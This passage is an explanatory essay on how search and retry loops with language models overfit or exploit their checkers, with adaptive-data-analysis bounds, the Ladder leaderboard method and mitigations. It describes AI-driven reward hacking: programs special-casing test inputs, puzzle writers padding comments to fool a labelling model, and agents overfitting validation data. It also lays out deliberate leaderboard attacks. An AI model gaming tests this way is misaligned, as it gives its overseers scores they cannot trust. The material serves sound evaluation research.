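A threshold loop set to stop at 90 would have ended by round 1,073, before this exploit appeared. No sensible threshold would have kept the genuine C compiler, whose visible score was only 53%. Stopping early helps when a genuine program can reach the threshold before an exploit does.

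The evolutionary runs also had no comparison with independent resampling. A model could drop these characters by accident in a fresh attempt, and keeping the highest score would then select that program too. This failure did not require detailed feedback, because the evaluator gave the broken program a score that no correct program could beat.

A search can also exploit a language model that acts as the judge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects researchers' accounts of unexpected results, including one from a system that tried to fill an archive with programming puzzles that needed different combinations of skills. One language model wrote the puzzles, and another labelled the skills each needed. When the archive started with only three examples, the first model began adding comments that listed impressive skills above simple, unrelated code. The second model copied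 these claims into its labels, so the archive appeared varied when it was not. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labeller.

In another account, an evolutionary search for prompts that elicit unsafe answers found text so unusual that the classifier scoring the answers began to mark safe ones as unsafe, and the search filled its archive with ineffective prompts. The researchers replaced the classifier's score with a judge that compared answers, which was harder to fool. These accounts each describe a single project and don't compare the search with fresh attempts.

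### Searches with an exact checker

This kind of search has produced some of its best results in mathematics, partly because researchers can often check the final object exactly. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs, asks a language model to modify the better ones, and scores the results. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested it on 67 problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 problems and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

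In one problem, the goal was to choose as many points as possible on a 64-by-64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. The previous record was 110 points, and AlphaEvolve found 112. A short program can check every set of three points with whole-number arithmetic, so it catches any invalid arrangement. The score measures exactly what the problem asks for, so a higher score always means a better solution.

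Other problems needed approximations, and the search exploited some of them. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon". It happened, for example, when their code checked a condition only at selected points although it had to hold everywhere. They designed several scores to block such solutions. One problem was to find a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others. Clustering the corners tightly makes the differences between distances small even when the distances are not equal, so they scored the ratios of the distances rather than the differences.

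Another problem asks for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another. Rounding errors could have given a good score to nearly parallel cylinders that meet extremely far away, so the score required every contact to lie inside a fixed cube. AlphaEvolve then took two hours to find an arrangement with an error of about $10^{-23}$. The arrangement is approximate, but close enough for mathematicians to try to turn it into a proof.

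Georgiev and colleagues used the distances instead of an exact count of touching pairs because a search can follow a gradual score more easily. Partial credit helped in the ten-test example for the same reason. But the gradual score had to allow near misses, which let the search exploit it with nearly parallel cylinders.

The two controlled comparisons varied the number of parallel processes and the language model, but not whether the model saw earlier programs. So they don't show how much of AlphaEvolve's success came from building on earlier solutions and how much came from making thousands of attempts.

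## How much can a checker reveal before its verdict becomes unreliable?

If Gallego had reported the speed on the unseen setting after every round, the models could have tuned their programs to it, as they did to the other settings. Each reply about a test lets later attempts fit that test, so a pass late in a loop can be weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt. *Adaptive data analysis* is the branch of statistics used to calculate how much weaker. It covers searches in which each new candidate depends on earlier results from the same data.

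### Why ordinary error bounds fail

Treat the test cases as a random sample of the inputs the user cares about. Let $N$ be the number of test cases (not the cap on attempts, as in earlier sections). Let $J$ be a program's average score over all the inputs and $\hat J$ its average over the test cases. If $B$ is the difference between the best and worst possible score on a case, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, gives

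$$P(\hat J-J>r)\le e^{-2Nr^2/B^2}.$$

With 150 cases, the chance of overstating one program's score by more than a tenth of the range is below 5%. For ten programs, the chance of overstating at least one score by that much is at most ten times as large, so 265 cases are enough to keep it below 5%.

Both calculations assume that nobody used the test cases to write the programs. A retry with feedback breaks that assumption. In the earlier example with ten hidden tests, a lookup table needed at most eleven attempts to pass them all, and it was useless on every other input.

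The damage can also build up from much smaller hints. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with 20,000 generated examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin flip, so no rule could predict the labels of new examples more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst used half of the examples to find numbers that seemed to correlate with the label, and kept only those that showed the same pattern in the other half. The analyst then combined 500 of them into one prediction rule.

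This rule appeared to be over 63% accurate on the second half. The analyst had used those examples only to confirm one number at a time, but each check favoured small coincidences, and the final rule added up 500 of them.

### Counting the possible histories

A guarantee is still possible if the replies are short enough. Suppose each reply is one bit indicating whether the new program beats the best so far, and the model's random choices are fixed in advance. The first program is fixed, the second has two possible versions, and the third has four. The three programs the model writes must come from a list of at most seven, and this list does not depend on the test cases. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to every program on the list, including the ones the model writes.

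In general, replies totalling $k$ bits allow at most $2^k$ histories. Gallego shows that the list, including the starting program, has at most $2^{k+1}$ entries. The chance that any of them has an overstated score is at most $2^{k+1}e^{-2Nr^2/B^2}$. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability $\beta$ and solving for $r$ gives

$$r=B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2+\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

For a long loop, the possible error grows as $\sqrt{k/N}$, so twice as many leaked bits require about twice as many test cases.

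Gallego applied the formula to ten rounds at 95% confidence. The table shows how many cases it takes to certify a score to within 0.1 of its range. The first row uses Hoeffding's inequality alone, the second and last rows are Gallego's, and the third uses the same formula as Gallego's.

| Reply after each round | Bits over ten rounds | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| None, with one program tested once | 0 | 150 |
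| Whether the program beats the best so far | 10 | 530 |
| One score, rounded to a hundredth of the range | 66 | 2,500 |
| Three numbers at full computer precision | 1,920 | 67,000 |

Gallego's loop measured only three settings per task. With three cases, even one-bit replies give an $r$ of 1.33 times the whole range, so the formula guarantees nothing. The last row probably overstates how much a model learns, because most of the 64 bits in a measured speed are noise, but the bound has to count all of them.

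The last row also assumes that the reply stays at three numbers as the test suite grows. If the reply instead lists which cases passed, $k$ grows in proportion to $N$, and adding cases no longer tightens the bound. After three such replies, the bound exceeds the whole range for a suite of any size.

The other extreme is a threshold loop that tells the model only that its attempt failed. A pass ends the loop, so the history before each retry can only be a run of failures. Ten attempts can therefore produce only ten possible programs, and 265 cases are enough, the same as for ten programs written in advance.

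### How to exploit one bit at a time

Gallego proves that one-bit replies can inflate a score at the same $\sqrt{k/N}$ rate if programs can recognise what kind of input they are running on, so in that case the rate is not just the result of a cautious proof.

Suppose the inputs fall into 12 equally common groups, and the checker has 48 test cases. Each group has four cases on average, but some have more by chance. Someone could pick two groups and write a program that beats a plain program on the first group and does worse than it by the same amount on the second. If the checker reports whether the new program scores at least as well as the plain one, the answer shows which group has more test cases, unless they are tied.

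Five more questions settle the other pairs. The final program does better on the larger group in each pair and worse on the smaller one. The gains outweigh the losses on the 48 test cases, but they cancel exactly over all inputs, so the program is no better overall than the plain one.

With $m$ groups and a gain or loss of $\sigma$ per case, the measured score rises on average by at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{8}\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}.$$

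The search never learns any of the test inputs. Even so, if $\sigma$ is half the range, six one-bit answers guarantee an average rise of about 3 points on a 100-point scale in this example. Gallego's simulations gave a rise of about 14 points.

This deliberate attack shows what is possible, but there is no evidence that a language model would find it from one-bit replies. The models in Gallego's experiments did not need it because they saw a speed for each setting.

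### The Ladder

Online competitions faced the same problem. Kaggle, a website for prediction contests, scores submissions on hidden answers and shows the scores on a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. A contestant submits random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that get at least half the answers right, and combines them by majority vote. The combined list is no better than chance on new questions, but after $T$ submissions scored on $N$ hidden answers, its leaderboard score can be too high by an amount of order $\sqrt{T/N}$.

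Their remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin:

```
best = lowest possible score
for each submission:
    score = average over the hidden cases
    if score > best + margin:
        best = score, rounded to the nearest multiple of margin
    report best
```

If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is $\eta$, the best score can rise only about $1/\eta$ times. The whole history of $T$ submissions is then just when the best score rose and to what value, which takes roughly $(1/\eta)\log T$ bits instead of a number for every submission. With $N$ test cases, the resulting error is about $\sqrt{\log T/(\eta N)}$, plus up to $\eta$ for improvements that the margin hides. A wider margin reduces the first term but increases the second. The best balance gives an error of order $(\log T/N)^{1/3}$, so even a very large number of submissions does little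 harm. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the dependence on the number of cases from $N^{-1/3}$ to $N^{-0.4}$ by adding randomness.

In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce, while the ordinary leaderboard's error grew rapidly. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest. The rankings barely changed, so the missing detail did little harm. However, the contest had little overfitting to begin with, so this test could not show a benefit.

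A score-keeping loop resembles a Ladder without a margin. It keeps any gain, however small, including gains from noise or from a code branch that handles a single test. Many loops also send the model the score of every failed attempt, which the Ladder withholds.

### When there are several scores to beat

The Ladder works because a single score can beat its previous best by a clear margin only a limited number of times. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens when users care about several scores and weigh them differently.

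Three models submitted in turn might have error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10% on two tasks. If both tasks count equally, the second model beats the first, and the third doesn't beat the second. If only the second task counts, the third model is the best so far. A leaderboard that supports both weightings has to release information about all three models.

The number of models that can set such records one after another can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only in proportion to $\log T$, where $T$ is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of $\log T$, the required size grows as $\sqrt T$. For 10,000 submissions, $\log T$ is about 9 and $\sqrt T$ is 100, leaving out constants. The $\sqrt T$ requirement remains even if the leaderboard names only an approximate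 winner, without scores.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked four collections of tests for language models. They chose two models with different strengths and created thousands of "routers", each of which used a random rule to send every question to one model or the other. One version of the leaderboard released a router's scores on each task unless an earlier entry was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The other released a router's overall score only if it set a new record. A final router sent each question to the model that most of the successful routers had chosen for that question.

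A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on unseen ones. The last two columns show the 90th-percentile gap, across 250 trials, between the leaderboard's best score and the best score on unseen questions.

| Test collection | Random routers | False winners, task scores | False winners, overall score | Error, task scores | Error, overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
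| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% | 10.5 points | 7.2 points |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% | 11.9 points | 3.5 points |

No final router ranked first on the unseen questions in any trial. Revealing task scores made the attack more effective on all four collections, but the overall score alone was often enough for it to succeed. These trials required no margin, so beating the record by any amount counted. Requiring a half-point margin on HELM Capabilities reduced false winners from 56.0% to 8.4% when only the overall score was revealed, and from 93.2% to 66.8% when task scores were revealed. Larger margins also began to hide real improvements.

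An ordinary retry loop makes far fewer attempts and doesn't follow such a plan. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in normal development. Their result is most relevant to long searches that report many scores, or that keep every program that is best on at least one measure.

### Research agents that did not need the details

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested searches run by real AI agents instead of by an attack. Claude Opus agents developed machine-learning models for eight datasets, with tasks such as recognising images, predicting income and generating text. Agents in one condition saw each model's full score on a validation set, the data used to compare attempts, while agents in the other learned only whether the model beat the best so far.

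On all eight datasets, agents given one-bit replies did as well as or slightly better than agents given full scores when tested on data that neither group had used. The extra digits probably helped little because the agents' main choices, such as model type or training method, had effects large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

The short replies also let the researchers bound the error in the validation score. They limited each search to 50 attempts and seven improvements, so they had to count only the possible positions of the improvements. This gives about 14 million histories at the seventh improvement, instead of the $2^{50}$ that 50 free bits would allow. With 5,000 validation examples, the score at that point is within 4.7 percentage points of the true score at 95% confidence. A tighter version of the bound gave at most about 2.5 points on the five classification datasets, and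 the actual gaps were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

A second experiment restricted what the agent could pass on. Agents saw full scores while they searched, and another agent summarised each improved strategy in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent received that summary and the training data, but not the code or the validation set. For 38 of 41 strategies, it came within 5% of the original performance or beat it. With an empty summary, it only matched the first attempt.

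Bertran and colleagues then deliberately made agents overfit by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. In all 38 cases, fresh agents with summaries of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce the validation result. They also failed in 6 of the other 64 cases, a false-alarm rate of 9%.

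The overfitting in this test was blatant, since agents often trained directly on the validation examples. A short summary might still include a subtler exploit. For example, "Return False for 1900" takes only a few tokens, and a fresh agent could follow it.

These results are consistent with the worst-case bounds. The bounds count every program a search could write after any possible history, but an actual agent may respond to most histories in much the same way. The validation sets also had at least 5,000 examples. With only three, the formula that gave 4.7 points gives 192, which guarantees nothing. Gallego used three settings, and the models produced programs that were fast only in the settings the loop measured.

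Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, tested a size in between. A small language model proposed changes to a program that predicts forest types, and the loop reused the same 2,000 evaluation examples for 200 rounds. Over 30 runs, an ordinary score-keeping loop accepted about 390 changes, 75 of which (19%) did not improve results on separate data. The researchers' method, REUSE, tells the model only which change the loop accepted and requires evidence strong enough to hold over all possible histories. It accepted no false improvements.

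The false improvements did little harm to the final program, which really gained 7.04 points with the ordinary loop and 7.02 with REUSE. The ordinary loop overstated its gain by 0.43 points, compared with 0.05 for REUSE. A simpler method that corrected for the number of comparisons, but not for dependence on earlier replies, also accepted no false improvements, so luck among many candidates may explain most of the 75. But that method accepted too few changes and gained only 2.35 points.

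### Errors that more tests cannot reveal

All of these bounds compare a score on some test cases with the score on all cases of the same kind. If $V$ is the score that reflects what the user wants, the full error has two parts:

$$\hat J-V=(\hat J-J)+(J-V).$$

Adaptive data analysis limits the first part. The second part comes from the checker itself, and shorter replies or more cases of the same kind don't reduce it. The programs that were supposed to save memory but kept every token would have scored just as well on a million more questions. Likewise, if the person who wrote the leap-year tests thought that no century year is a leap year, program B would pass any number of new tests from that person, and the correct program A would fail.

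To find such a fault, someone has to check something different. In *SpecBench*, both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, and Zhao and colleagues could tell them apart only with tests that combined several features. A hidden set of single-feature tests would probably not have revealed the difference. When the tests are wrong, a loop needs other remedies, such as letting the agent stop and flag the task, or using a model whose training included wrong tests.

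The theory also does not apply directly to a few fixed, hand-picked settings, because they are not a random sample. Gallego recommends hiding a value that a model cannot guess. The Kyber task could use one of a few well-known moduli from public standards, so a program could include a branch for each. If the hidden value is one of 100,000 equally likely problem sizes, a program with 100 branches covers only 0.1% of them. Gallego proved that hiding a value this way protects against exploits that name particular values. It does not stop a program from favouring a whole range of sizes or using a method that suits only evenly spread data.

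### What to change in the loop, and what it costs

**Less detailed replies** limit how closely later attempts can fit the tests. Bertran and colleagues' agents did no worse with them, but those agents had training data to learn from. A model that is debugging code may need the details to find the bug. On *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark for repairing graphics-chip programs, GPT-5.4 solved 31.0% of the tasks within five attempts with the least informative replies and 43.7% with the most informative. For other models, the difference between the best and worst levels of detail was as small as 3.8 points, and Kimi did best at an intermediate level. The right amount of detail therefore depends on the model and has to be measured.

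**A cap on attempts** also limits what the model can learn, but it leaves some hard tasks unsolved. The cap has to cover every loop that uses the same tests. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one contestant uses several accounts on a Ladder leaderboard, the required number of test cases grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Twenty agents that share their results are similar to one contestant with twenty accounts.

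Using fresh tests for each attempt removes the problem of reuse, because nobody can fit a program to cases that do not exist yet. Certifying every score to within 0.1 of the range over ten rounds would take 265 new cases per round, or 2,650 in total, however detailed the replies are. Reusing the same cases would take 530 with one-bit replies and 67,000 with full numerical replies. Fresh tests are practical when a program can generate them along with the correct answers, but expensive when people have to write them.

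**A held-out final check** needs the fewest cases to certify one finished program. It takes 150, however long the search was and however much the visible tests revealed. Those cases can't be used to guide the model during the search, and they work for only one check. If the search resumes after a failed check, the failure becomes feedback to the model, so the next check needs new cases. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) likewise advises competitions to judge the final result only on examples that never contributed to a reported score.

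Even choosing among finalists can inflate a score, because the top finalist wins partly by luck. To limit this, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, fix the shortlist when the search ends and switch to separate test items. They repeatedly split these items in two, using one part to choose a finalist and the other to score it.

The final check also has to measure what the search was improving. In Gallego's experiments, a check for correct output alone would have caught only two of the 16 speed-ups that failed to carry over. A program can also fail hidden tests without exploiting the visible ones, so *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for reward hacking, counts a program as an exploit only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers.

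Dwork and colleagues offer a compromise for a loop that needs to consult hidden tests many times. The loop compares the program's visible and hidden scores. If they are close, it reports only that they are close. If not, it reports the hidden score with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. In the coin-flip experiment, this kept the analyst from overfitting. The method loses some precision, and the hidden tests have to be retired once the budget runs out.

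### The leap-year loop again

The original checker for `is_leap` reuses the years 2024, 2023 and 1900. If it returns only "Your solution failed", the model has no particular reason to write a special case for 1900, but a model that left out the rule about centuries gets no help. The full message, "`is_leap(1900)`: expected False, got True", helps a model make an honest repair, but it also contains all the information required for exploit C.

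Suppose the checker tests each attempt on an ordinary leap year, an ordinary non-leap year, a random multiple of 400, and a random century year between 1600 and 3500 that is not a multiple of 400. Program A always passes. Program B always fails on the multiple of 400. Program C passes only if the last year is 1900 again, which has a 1 in 15 chance because there are 15 such century years in the range.

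Randomly chosen years would work much less well. The first attempt is wrong for only 3 years in 400, so it would take about 400 random years to catch the error 95% of the time. Program B is wrong for only 1 year in 400 and would take about 1,200. The four-year test does better because whoever designed it knew where the rule changes.

After at most five attempts, the loop can run a final check on three distinct, unused century years that are not multiples of 400. C can pass at most one of them. If the program fails, the loop reports the task as unsolved and does not retry with the same years.

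All of this requires correct answers for years that nobody chose in advance. A calendar library can supply them for a leap-year program. Most programs that people ask a model to write have no such reference, so someone has to spend time on each new test.
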